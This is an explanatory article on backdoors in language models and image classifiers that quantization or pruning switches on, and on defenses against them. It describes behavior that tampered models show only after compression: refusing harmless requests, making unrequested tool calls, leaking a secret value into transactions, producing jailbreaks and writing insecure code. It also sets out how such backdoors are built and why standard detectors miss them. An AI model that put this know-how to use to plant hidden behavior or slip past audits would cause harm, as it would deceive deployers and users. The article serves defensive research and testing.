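# Defenses against backdoors triggered by quantization and pruning

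## How compression can switch on a hidden behavior

A neural network consists of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. A large language model has billions of weights, each normally stored as a 16- or 32-bit number after training. People who want to run such a model on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card usually compress it first. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often eight or four. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Users expect the compressed model to behave like the original, only slightly worse.

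An attacker who plants a compression-triggered backdoor deliberately breaks that expectation. They tamper with a model so that the original (the full-precision, unpruned model as published) looks benign and misbehaves only after a user quantizes or prunes it. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) tampered with StarCoder-3b, a small open model that writes program code. At full precision, 82.6% of its completions were free of the security flaws they tested for, compared with 70.5% for the untampered model, so the tampered version looked safer on this measure. After 8-bit quantization, only 2.8% of the tampered model's completions were free of those flaws.

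### Quantization and rounding cells

The simplest quantizer lays an evenly spaced grid over the number line and moves each weight to the nearest grid point, a rule known as round-to-nearest. The distance between neighboring grid points is the step size, s. With a step size of 0.1 the grid runs 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on, and the quantizer stores a weight of 0.34 as 0.3. In symbols, a weight w becomes

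$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s),$$

which here is 0.1 × round(3.4) = 0.3. The compressed file holds only the integer 3, plus one copy of s that many weights share, and that is where the memory saving comes from. The difference between the weight and its quantized value, 0.04 in this case, is the rounding error. Under this rule it never exceeds half a step.

Rounding turns every value between 0.25 and 0.35 into 0.3. This range is the rounding cell of 0.3, and its ends are the rounding boundaries. In general, the cell around a stored value ŵ runs from ŵ − s/2 to ŵ + s/2, where s is the spacing between stored values. The compressed file doesn't record where in its cell a weight was before rounding.

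The step size usually comes from the weights themselves. Three common quantizers, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, share a scheme that Egashira and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper. They split the weights into blocks, divide each block by its largest absolute value, and round each result to the nearest entry in a fixed list of values between −1 and 1. The largest weight in a block, by absolute value, therefore sets the grid for the whole block. If the list has fifteen evenly spaced entries, about what four bits allow, and the largest weight is 0.7, the grid runs from −0.7 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, as in the example.

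Real grids are often uneven. NF4, a 4-bit format, spaces its sixteen values to suit weights that follow a bell curve, so its rounding cells are narrow near zero and wider further out. Other quantizers do more than round. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) contrasts two that rely on calibration data, a small set of ordinary inputs. AWQ uses the data to choose a scale for each channel of a layer, then rounds every weight independently. GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts those still to come to compensate for each error, so the stored value of one weight depends on others. The GGUF formats, used by the popular local-inference programs llama.cpp and ollama, include a family called k-quants. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes how a k-quant searches for the scale, and in some variants the offset, that keeps the rounding error small across a group of weights. Under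 GPTQ and the k-quants, a weight's rounding cell can therefore shift when other weights change.

### Why a clean test of the original does not certify the compressed model

Two models that differ at full precision can become identical after quantization. For example, if their only difference is that one has a weight of 0.34 where the other has 0.26, quantization with a step size of 0.1 rounds both weights to 0.3.

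A small change to one weight has little effect, but small changes to many weights add up. For example, a unit that multiplies a thousand inputs of 1 by weights of 0.3 and adds the results gets 300. If every weight rises to 0.34, the sum becomes 340, which may be enough to change what the rest of the network does. The quantized unit still gets 300 because each weight rounds to 0.3 as before.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, put this formally. For a quantizer Q and a model M, they consider the set of all full-precision models that Q maps to the same compressed model:

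$$\mathcal{E}_Q(M) = \{M' : Q(M') = Q(M)\}.$$

For plain rounding, this set is a box with one dimension per weight, and each side is that weight's rounding cell. They call it a Quantization Behavioral Equivalence Class, a slightly confusing name because they prove that its members need not behave alike at full precision.

Two models can give different outputs and still quantize to the same model. At least one weight has a rounding cell of positive width, meaning a range of values that all round to the same quantized value. Suppose such a weight affects the model's output on a given input. As it moves across its cell while the other weights stay fixed, the output changes continuously, so two values in the cell give different outputs. Both values round to the same quantized value, so the two models are identical after quantization. If the model was nearly undecided between two answers on that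 input, moving the weight within its cell can flip the answer.

This result is weak on its own, because a changed number on one input is not yet a backdoor, and the argument doesn't quantify how differently two models in one box can behave. Measuring that requires experiments, where an attacker can change a huge number of weights at once. Dardini and colleagues tampered with M2M100, a translation model with 1.2 billion weights, to make it swap friend and foe in military messages. The tampered model inverted none of the relevant terms at full precision, but 85.02% of them after NF4 quantization. They ran each experiment only once, on synthetic messages, so the exact percentage is not very reliable, but the gap is far too large to be ordinary rounding noise.

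Testing a model at full precision therefore does not certify its quantized version. Suppose model A misbehaves, model B is benign, and both lie in the same box, so they quantize to exactly the same model. If the attacker publishes B and the user runs the quantized version, no amount of full-precision testing of B will show how that version behaves. Quantizers aim to preserve behavior, so the quantized model will tend to misbehave much as A does, and a better quantizer may only make this more reliable. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) describe such an attack in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*. They reported it to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that adjusting its implementation would not fix the problem, because the cause lies in the general design of quantization after training.

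### Pruning by importance score

A pruning method gives each weight an importance score and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero until it reaches a chosen share, often half. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, studied the three methods that come with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its absolute value. Wanda multiplies that absolute value by the overall size of the inputs that reach the weight on calibration data:

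$$\text{score} = |w| \cdot \lVert x \rVert_2.$$

Magnitude pruning and Wanda can rank the same weights differently. Magnitude pruning keeps a weight of 0.34 over a weight of 0.05. But if the inputs to the smaller weight have a size of 10 and those to the larger one have a size of 1, Wanda scores the smaller weight 0.5 and the larger one 0.34, so it keeps the smaller one. SparseGPT, the third method, uses a score that is roughly the square of Wanda's and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it deletes.

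Pruning discards information, as rounding does. Under magnitude pruning, two models that differ only in the weights below the cutoff become identical. Unlike rounding, pruning depends on how all the weights in a layer rank against each other, and Wanda and SparseGPT also depend on the calibration data. An attacker therefore has to predict which weights will be removed.

### Three routes from a benign original to a misbehaving compressed model

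In the rounding-cell route, the attacker keeps each published weight inside the rounding cell of the corresponding weight in a misbehaving model, so both models have the same weights after quantization. For LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, the attacker can calculate the cells exactly, which guarantees the match. The attacker can't calculate exact cells for the k-quants, but Egashira and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* that estimated ranges worked well enough across nine k-quant formats. They concluded that a complicated quantizer is not a defense in itself. How well an attack built for one quantizer works on another varies a good deal with the model and the pair of quantizers.

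The outlier route distorts the grid by putting one very large weight in a block. Setting one weight to 7.0 in the earlier block, where the largest was 0.7, spreads the fifteen grid points 1.0 apart, so every weight smaller than 0.5 in size rounds to 0. *Widening the Gap* (2026) uses this effect to make chosen weights collapse to zero, and reports high success against AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF I-quants (a GGUF family that uses calibration data), where earlier attacks had failed. A weight of 0.34 now moves by 0.34 when rounded, compared with 0.04 on the undistorted grid. Defenses based on small movements near rounding boundaries may therefore not work against this attack.

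An attacker can tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only after pruning. The attacker puts the misbehavior in weights that pruning will probably keep and offsets it with weights that pruning will probably delete. The unpruned model behaves well, but pruning removes the offset. The user chooses the pruning method, the share of weights to delete and the calibration data, so the attacker has no guarantee comparable to the one that exact rounding cells provide for quantization. Egashira and colleagues still got misbehavior from all three of vLLM's pruning methods.

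### Triggers, and the behaviors studied

An ordinary backdoor activates when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a fixed phrase in a prompt. Some compression-triggered backdoors also need such a trigger. In the image classifiers of Ma and colleagues, the trigger had no effect at full precision, but after quantization the classifiers misclassified images that contained it and handled other images normally. Other compression-triggered backdoors need no trigger in the input. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) defines the language-model version of the problem with quantization as the sole condition.

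Misbehavior that compression alone activates can show up on ordinary prompts if a tester runs the compressed model and checks for that misbehavior. The same test can miss a backdoor that has its own trigger. The distinction is not always clear, though. Liu and Yan trained agents to respond to trigger phrases, but in their case study a 4-bit agent misbehaved without one.

Work on language models has concentrated on five behaviors.

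| Behavior | What the compressed model does | What counts as a success for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Works a word or brand of the attacker's choosing into its answers | The target appears in the answer |
| Over-refusal | Turns down harmless requests | The model refuses a harmless request |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests that the original refuses | A judge, often another language model, rates the answer as harmful |
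| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | An automatic code analyzer finds a flaw |
| Unwanted tool calls | Calls a tool nobody asked for, or slips a planted value into a legitimate call | The tool's name or the planted value appears in the call |

An agent is a language model that can operate other software. That software may execute an unwanted tool call before anyone has read it, whereas someone usually has to act on bad text before it has an effect. However, tool calls are the easiest of the five behaviors to score, because a string match shows whether a known payload appeared.

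The table leaves out some behaviors, such as the friend-and-foe mistranslation and a slant in political summaries that Dardini and colleagues also induced. It also leaves out cruder damage. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier that scored 93.2% at full precision but 10.0%, chance level for ten classes, after 8-bit quantization. Ordinary accuracy testing of the compressed model would catch that immediately. Their narrower attacks, aimed at one class or even one image, would be much easier to miss.

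The research began with image classifiers. In April 2021 Tian, Suya and colleagues, in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, hid backdoors that 8-bit quantization or pruning would activate, and recommended testing a model in the form in which it will run. Ma and colleagues followed in August with attacks on two commercial toolkits, TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, and Hong and colleagues in October with attacks that needed no input trigger. Attacks on language models followed in 2024, when Egashira and colleagues adapted the rounding-cell approach to LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. Members of the same group extended the attacks to GGUF files and to pruning in 2025. In 2026 the outlier approach made attacks on AWQ and GPTQ possible, and in September of that year Liu and Yan turned to tool-using agents.

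### What the defender holds

These studies mostly assume the same attacker, who controls the model's training up to publication and can study any public quantizer or pruning method, but cannot change the user's software or alter the model afterwards. An adaptive attacker also knows which defense the user will apply and designs the tampered model to withstand it.

The papers agree less about what the defender has and knows. Seo and colleagues assume the defender has the original model, a locally quantized copy and a small set of ordinary data, but does not know whether the model is compromised and has no examples of the misbehavior. The last condition rules out trying several settings of a defense and keeping the one under which attacks fail most often, since a real deployer has no known attack to measure. Seo and colleagues point out that several published defenses choose their settings this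 way.

Making a k-quant file takes more computation than rounding at load time, so third parties commonly make these files and upload them for others to download, as *Mind the Gap* describes. Egashira and colleagues counted more than 70,000 k-quant models on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2025. Someone who downloads one may have only the compressed file. Liu and Yan consider this common among users of agents, with the original either missing or untrusted. Without the original, a user cannot compare behavior before and after compression or compress the model by another method.

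A trusted clean copy is even rarer. If the attacker published a fine-tuned model, an untampered version of that fine-tune may not exist. The public model it started from may be available, but an honest fine-tune would also differ from that model. Defenders therefore often use the suspect uncompressed model as their reference. This is reasonable because the attacker has deliberately made that model behave well, and Seo and colleagues base their repair method on this.

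### Attack success rate and utility

Nearly every evaluation of a defense reports the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behavior appears. If the backdoor has a trigger, the test cases contain it. Hong and colleagues use the term differently, for the increase in misbehavior beyond what quantization causes in a clean model, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

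A tampered model can comply with some harmful requests even before it is quantized, so the baseline for judging a defense is not always zero. In one of the jailbreak tests that Seo and colleagues ran on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, the tampered model complied with 14.89% of harmful requests at full precision and 88.22% after quantization. A defense that reduced the quantized model's compliance to 15% would have returned it to its full-precision level.

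Utility is a model's performance on ordinary tasks. For image classifiers, it is measured by clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free images that the model labels correctly. For language models, researchers use benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, or HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defense works unless the model also keeps its utility, since a model that produces only gibberish never completes a jailbreak.

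A defense's measured effect on utility also depends on whether the baseline is the full-precision model or the undefended quantized one. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 64.36% on MMLU at full precision and 60.70% after quantization with no defense, a loss of 3.66 percentage points from compression alone. A defense that raised the quantized model's score by two points would improve on the undefended version but still leave it below the full-precision score.

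## Testing the compressed model against the original

Before deploying a compressed model, a user can run it next to the original and look for differences. Software engineers call this differential testing. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) traces the method to a 1998 proposal to run the same test cases on several comparable programs and treat any disagreement as a possible bug. For a compression-triggered backdoor, the reference is the suspect original. Liu and Yan, whose tampered agents passed every weight statistic they checked, consider this comparison the real opportunity for detection. Dardini and colleagues also recommend it, but leave designing and validating a working test to future work.

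### The procedure

1. Compress the model exactly as it will run in production, with the same quantizer or pruning settings, inference software and add-ons.
2. Collect prompts that resemble real use, plus prompts aimed at the behaviors that would do the most damage.
3. Run every prompt through both versions with the same system prompt, chat template, tool list and decoding settings. Temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next token, removes most random variation.
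4. Score both sets of outputs in the same way. If a person or a language model does the judging, hide which version produced which answer.
5. Compare the differences with those that the same compression causes in clean models, and investigate any excess.

Tests of the compressed model should include any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model for a task. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that puts the backdoor in the adapter and leaves the base model unchanged, so testing the quantized base without the adapter would miss it. The attack succeeded in at most 7.33% of cases when the base was at full precision. When the base was quantized, it succeeded in at least 47.67% of cases for each of the five methods used to build the adapter.

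Scoring is harder when the tester doesn't know what the attacker wants. For content injection, the tester can count how many answers contain each word and see which words become more common after compression. When Seo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a planted brand name appeared in none of the original model's answers but in 18% to 76% of the quantized model's, depending on the attack. A word count would very probably put that name at the top of the list without the tester having to guess it first. Refusals and tool calls are simpler, since the tester can compare how often each version produces them.

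### Differences that ordinary compression causes

Compression changes a clean model's answers too, and by more than accuracy scores suggest. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measures flips, the share of answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues measured flips in five open models in *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). When they compressed Teuken-7B to 4 bits, its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of its answers flipped. On 1,838 questions, that is about 89 answers, of which roughly 46 became incorrect and 43 became correct.

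McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the prompts on which both versions agree and checks whether the rest split evenly. If b prompts change in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

It exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when both directions are equally likely. For Teuken it is 9/89, or about 0.1, so the flips don't lean either way. A backdoor should make them lean. Suppose six prompts get a bad answer only from the compressed model, and none get one only from the original. The chance of so lopsided a split is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. (With counts this small, that exact calculation is better than the formula.)

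A lopsided split shows that compression changed the behavior, but not that someone tampered with the model. Qamar and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary quantization can destroy a model's safety training while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. A clean model might therefore comply with more harmful requests after quantization, just as a backdoored one would.

Probabilities allow a finer comparison than answers. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two versions assign to each possible next token v:

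$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v} |P(v)-Q(v)|.$$

The distance between the original and compressed models' predictions runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. In the Teuken test it was 0.560, so more than half of the probability had moved in a model that nobody had tampered with.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over tokens drawn from P. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to models and found that all of them kept their baseline accuracy while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small, in natural-log units, limits the total variation distance to about 0.07. Clean compression can therefore produce a distance below 0.07 or one eight times as large, depending on the model and the format,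 so no universal cutoff will separate clean models from tampered ones.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the KL divergence function built into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original. In a comparison of two ways of executing the same model, the function was off by more than 600% at ordinary 32-bit and 16-bit precision, while a calculation from the model's raw output scores was off by less than 0.05%. Even a correctly calculated average barely changes if a backdoor affects one prompt in a thousand, so distances are best used alongside behavior scores.

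The baseline should come from clean models compressed in the same way. Seo and colleagues did this for internal activations. They measured how far quantization moved a tampered model's hidden states, relative to their size, and subtracted the movement in a clean counterpart under the same quantizer:

$$\Delta D = D_{\text{tampered}} - D_{\text{clean}}.$$

The excess was positive in the representative cases examined, although its pattern across layers varied. A deployer who lacks a clean counterpart can instead use the public model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, along with other fine-tunes of it from trusted sources. The deployer can also measure how quantization changes behavior in each model and subtract the clean models' change from the suspect's. If quantization raises the refusal rate by 2 percentage points in the clean models and by 14 in the suspect, the excess is 12 points.

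Comparing the suspect with several clean models is much better than comparing it with one, because it reduces false alarms. If a clean suspect would behave like any other model in the group, the chance that it changes more than all k comparison models is 1/(k + 1), which is 20% with four models and 5% with nineteen. A model fine-tuned for an unusual purpose may not resemble the others, so a larger change is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

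### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the compressed model fails on a fraction p of the prompts it might receive, and a tester draws n of those prompts at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the compressed model shows no failures in 300 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. With 150 prompts, the bound is about 2%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 prompts without a failure.

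Comparing the two models looks promising for detecting backdoors that need no trigger. Seo and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior with 150 prompts per behavior. The lowest attack success rate after quantization, averaged over three formats, was 10.89%, for over-refusal on the small chat model Gemma-2-2B-it. At that rate, 40 prompts have a 99% chance of producing at least one unwarranted refusal. One refusal would be weak evidence of a backdoor, since the original also refused 1.11% of harmless requests. But with 150 prompts, the tester should see a clear difference, with about 16 refusals from the quantized model and one or two from the original.

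The bound holds only for inputs like those sampled, and this makes it nearly worthless against an unknown trigger. Let q be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, a the failure rate when it is present and b the failure rate when it is absent. The test measures

$$r = qa + (1-q)b.$$

If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, q is practically zero and the test measures only b. A sample of 300 prompts has a 0.03% chance of including the phrase. The model can get a perfect score even if a is 100%, in which case it misbehaves whenever the attacker chooses to send the phrase.

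Backdoors sometimes fire without their trigger. Liu and Yan tested six backdoored agents on trigger-free prompts in three quantized formats. The backdoor that called an extra tool never fired, but the one that planted a value in a legitimate call fired on about 9% of prompts on average and 13% at most. Liu and Yan describe the backdoor as silent on normal traffic, which seems too strong for the one that planted a value. At a 9% rate, fifty prompts would have a 99% chance of exposing it, provided the scorer could recognize a planted value.

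A tester can also search for the trigger. The search doesn't have to find the exact wording, at least for the agent Liu and Yan tried. The extra-tool attack succeeded 90% of the time with the original phrase and 79% of the time with the whole surrounding sentence reworded. They recommend pairing a trigger search with the comparison across precisions but didn't test one. For image classifiers, *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* presents DFLARE, which searches for inputs on which a compressed model and its original disagree. Ordinary compression also produces such inputs, so a defender would still need the clean baseline.

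### One agent served at two precisions

Liu and Yan ran such a comparison on a tampered agent with 9 billion weights. They served it through two endpoints that loaded identical files from disk. One ran the model at 16-bit precision (FP16), and the other quantized it to NF4. Both used the same system prompt, tools, chat template and sampling settings. The agent could call an investment calculator, a Fibonacci generator, a palindrome checker and a diagnostic tool for submitting trace data. The attacker targeted the diagnostic tool, and companies often leave such reporting tools connected to their agents.

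When prompted for the return on $1,000 invested at 5% for five years, the FP16 agent called the calculator and stopped in all 10 runs. In each of its 10 runs, the NF4 agent called the calculator and then called the diagnostic tool nine times with invented trace IDs. When asked to search the web for facts about Mars, the NF4 agent again called the diagnostic tool in all 10 runs and the FP16 agent in none, even though the search result contained nothing malicious.

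Adding the trigger phrase to the investment prompt didn't make the original FP16 agent call the diagnostic tool, but it did corrupt the end of the agent's output in every run. This was a faint sign of tampering that a tester would see only if they happened to try the right phrase.

Ten runs of one prompt at temperature 0 amount to little more than one observation. They show that the difference is repeatable, but they are no useful guide to how either version behaves on other prompts. The study also covers only one 9B model with an invented list of four tools. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, Liu and Yan found that the attack fired in all 30 runs with the trigger in a tool's output and in none of the 30 runs with clean output. Whether a quantized agent misfires without its trigger therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

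In the benchmark, this same NF4 model had made no unwanted calls on trigger-free prompts. Each prompt came with its own tool list, and none of the lists included the diagnostic tool, so the agent could not call it. The test should therefore offer the agent every tool it will have in production.

Single-turn prompts can also miss backdoor behavior. In a simulated banking task, the quantized agent copied a secret account value from an attacker's memo into an outgoing transaction in all 20 runs for each secret. The FP16 version did so in none of 100 runs. The value reached the agent only through an earlier tool call, so only a multi-step test could reveal the leak.

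Liu and Yan also tried schema-constrained decoding, which forces the agent's output to fit a fixed format, here a valid tool call. They tested it on a simpler version of their attack, in a 4B model quantized to NF4.

| Payload | Free output | Constrained output | Retry after a format error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tool call | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Planted value in a legitimate call | 100% | 100% | 100% |

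Constrained decoding is a partial defense at best. It blocked the payload that added an extra call, but not the one that planted a value inside a call, because that call's format was valid. Retrying stopped neither payload, since the malicious calls parsed correctly the first time. Constrained decoding also reduced performance on ordinary tasks, from 51% to 37% of the base model's level in the extra-call test and from 34% to 14% in the planted-value test. The simpler attack had already caused most of the drop in those scores, so the same constraint might reduce performance less in a less damaged agent.

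### Paired measurements in translation and political summaries

The experiments by Dardini and colleagues show what a paired test detects when it targets the right content. They counted how many friend-or-foe terms each of two translation models inverted, using 1,000 test messages. Neither model inverted any at full precision.

| Model | Inverted after 8-bit quantization (LLM.int8()) | Inverted after 4-bit quantization (NF4) |
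|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 55.96% | 82.27% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 83.32% | 85.02% |

A general quality score would have been a much weaker warning. When M2M100 was quantized to NF4, 85% of the critical terms flipped, but BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 33.42 to 31.30. A tester watching BLEU alone could easily attribute that drop to ordinary compression.

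Their other experiment tested political slant, for which there is no obvious correct answer. Two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, summarized political texts before and after quantization, using identical prompts and decoding settings, and a separate classifier scored the slant of each summary from 0 to 1. Llama's scores moved toward the attacker's side by 0.29 under 8-bit quantization and 0.33 under NF4, and Gemma's moved by 0.22 and 0.24. These shifts are measured relative to the full-precision models, so they don't establish that the originals were neutral. A pairwise test can detect a change even if they weren't.

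All four models have only about 1 billion parameters. Each experiment was run only once, so small gaps such as 0.22 against 0.24 are not evidence of a difference. The stance experiments also did not include a clean model quantized in the same way, so some of the shift could come from ordinary compression or from quirks of the classifier.

### Running standard backdoor detectors on the compressed model

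Researchers have built many detectors for ordinary backdoors, which are active at every precision. A compression-triggered backdoor is active after compression, so it seems natural to run those detectors on the compressed model. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five of them on image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and GTSRB (traffic signs), with a small white square as the trigger, and ran each detector at three precisions.

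| Precision | Detections | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 2 of 10 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8-bit (INT8) | 0 of 10 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Simulated 4-bit (INT4) | 1 of 10 | 91.0% | 99.3% |

The detection rate fell from 20% to 0% under INT8 while the backdoor kept working. This drop amounts to two lost detections, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four detectors had already failed at full precision, where Pandey and Ye ran them with standard settings and no tuning.

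Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the network assign any image to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so its target class needs an unusually small change. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the target class needed a change of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1, enough to flag it. On the INT8 model, every class needed a change of size 27.9, so none stood out.

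Pandey and Ye attribute this to flat stretches and jumps that quantization creates in the function being searched. A simpler explanation may be that the search couldn't compute the gradients it follows, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) points out that current tools do not directly support computing gradients for quantized models. The identical results for every class also suggest that the search made no progress. If so, a suitable tool might still find the backdoor's signature.

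A tester can compute gradients for the compressed model by copying its rounded weights into an ordinary floating-point model. The simulated INT4 models worked this way, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor on GTSRB. It missed the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where 4-bit rounding had cut the model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

Earlier results on actual compression-triggered backdoors were also mixed. Ma and colleagues built a floating-point emulator of TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit arithmetic and ran four detectors on their tampered image classifiers. Neural Cleanse flagged four of the nine quantized models, although the paper's text and table list different sets of four. STRIP, which blends an incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, could again tell images with the trigger from clean ones after quantization. Because it needs an image with the trigger,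 it can monitor a deployed model but can't test one beforehand. The other two detectors, ABS and MNTD, failed. Ma and colleagues then made a backdoor that worked only on images from one class, and none of the four detectors caught it.

Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantization, which makes sense for the ordinary backdoor they studied. A compression-triggered backdoor, however, gives a detector almost nothing to find in the original model, so their advice to test the exact deployment configuration and watch for changes after quantization is more suitable. None of these experiments involved language models, and Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to them because it runs one search per class, and a model that writes free text has no short list of classes. For now, a clean result from such a detector adds little confidence.

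### What the testing costs

Differential testing leaves the model unchanged, so it causes no loss of utility, but it takes compute and evaluator time. Running 1,000 prompts through the original and compressed versions of a suspect model and 19 clean models produces 40,000 answers, though the clean baseline can be reused for other models of the same family under the same quantizer. Each additional compressed format needs its own test, as Ma and colleagues point out, and testing under several quantizers multiplies the work again.

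Either model can be hard to run on the hardware a tester has. The weights of a 9B model take about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits, so someone compressing the model to fit a small device may have to rent a machine to run the original. The compressed model can be slow on a processor it wasn't designed for. Ma and colleagues needed about 6 seconds per image to run an 8-bit TensorFlow Lite model on an ordinary PC, or 83 hours for 50,000 images. Their emulator cut a full training pass to about 2 minutes, but a tester who uses an emulator has to check that it matches the real device.

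The time needed to evaluate outputs depends on the behavior being tested. A script can match tool names and known strings in almost no time, but a human or another model has to judge refusals, harmful answers and slanted summaries, and someone has to check a sample of those verdicts. A user who has only the compressed model can still compare its failure rates with those of clean models in the same format, though this is a weaker test.

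## Looking for tampering in the weights

Behavioral tests can miss a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger. A deployer can inspect the weights without knowing the trigger, in little more than one pass through the file. A statistic that reliably separates tampered weights from clean ones would be very useful, but the evidence for one is weak so far.

### Counting weights near the rounding boundaries

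In the rounding-cell route, the attacker trains a misbehaving model to behave well at full precision. If a training step moves a weight out of its cell, the attacker moves it back to the nearest edge. Weights that the training pushes hard might therefore pile up at the edges, and a boundary check tests for this.

For a weight w in a cell that runs from a to b, the relative position is t = (w − a)/(b − a), which goes from 0 at one edge to 1 at the other. The near-boundary fraction F is the share of weights with t below ε or above 1 − ε, for some small margin ε. If positions are uniform, each of the two bands holds a share ε of the weights, so

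$$E[F] = 2\varepsilon.$$

With a margin of 1%, the expected fraction is 2%. In the cell from 0.25 to 0.35, the bands run from 0.250 to 0.251 and from 0.349 to 0.350.

For n independent weights, the standard error of the fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{100{,}000{,}000}} = 0.000014,$$

or 0.0014 percentage points, when n is 100 million. If tampering added one weight in 10,000 to the bands, the fraction would rise by 0.01 points, about seven standard errors. Real weights aren't fully independent, but even if 100 million of them were worth only a million independent ones, the standard error would be just 0.014 points.

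Sampling noise is therefore not the obstacle, but the defender still has to know what the fraction would be in a clean model of the same kind, and whether tampering changes it at all.

Clean weights don't follow the uniform rule exactly. When a quantizer scales each block by its largest weight, that weight lands on a grid value, far from any boundary. In blocks of 64, this alone lowers the expected fraction from 2% to 1.97%, a shift of about 22 standard errors without any tampering. The 16-bit format of the original weights also causes deviations. In bfloat16, a common choice, neighboring values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart. A 4-bit cell of width 0.1 contains about fifty such values, but an 8-bit cell of width 0.0055 contains only two or three, so whether any of them falls in a band is largely chance.

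Tampering can also leave the fraction unchanged. Suppose the attacker's training moves every weight by a share d of its cell's width, up or down with equal probability, and stops it at the edge. Then

$$F = \begin{cases} 2\varepsilon & \text{if } d \le \varepsilon,\\ d + \varepsilon & \text{if } d > \varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

With a margin of 1%, moving weights by 5% triples the fraction inside the bands from 2% to 6%. Moving them by 0.5% leaves the fraction at 2% because as many weights leave the bands as enter them, even though 0.5% of the weights now sit exactly on an edge. A narrower band would reveal the weights on the edges, as far as the precision of the stored numbers allows.

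### The statistics of a tampered agent

Liu and Yan compared clean and tampered versions of two models, Hammer2.1-1.5B and Qwen3.5-4B, using the boundary count and three other statistics. They give these representative values:

| Statistic | What it might reveal | Clean | Tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-boundary fraction | Weights crowded at cell edges | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Dominant singular-value share | A change built from a few strong patterns | 0.105 | 0.105 |
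| Kurtosis | Unusually large weights | 3.50 | 3.49 |
| Relative quantization error | Unusually large rounding errors | 0.094 | 0.094 |

A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values measure the strengths of those patterns. The attack adds at most 16 such patterns to each matrix it changes, so the strongest pattern's share might have grown. Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each weight's distance from the mean, so a few huge weights can dominate it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

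The relative quantization error, which is the overall size of the rounding errors divided by that of the weights, is a second, cruder boundary check. On an even grid with spacing s, the average squared error is s²/12 for weights spread uniformly between the edges and s²/4 for weights at an edge. Moving 10% of the weights from uniform positions to the edges would multiply the average squared error by 1.2, which would raise a relative error of 0.094 to about 0.103.

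Liu and Yan report that every statistic matched to three or four significant figures. Near-boundary fractions that agree to three figures could still differ by 0.01 percentage points, which is seven standard errors at 100 million weights. But a defender without a clean copy couldn't use a difference that small, because the clean models differ from the uniform prediction of 2% by at least 0.05 points.

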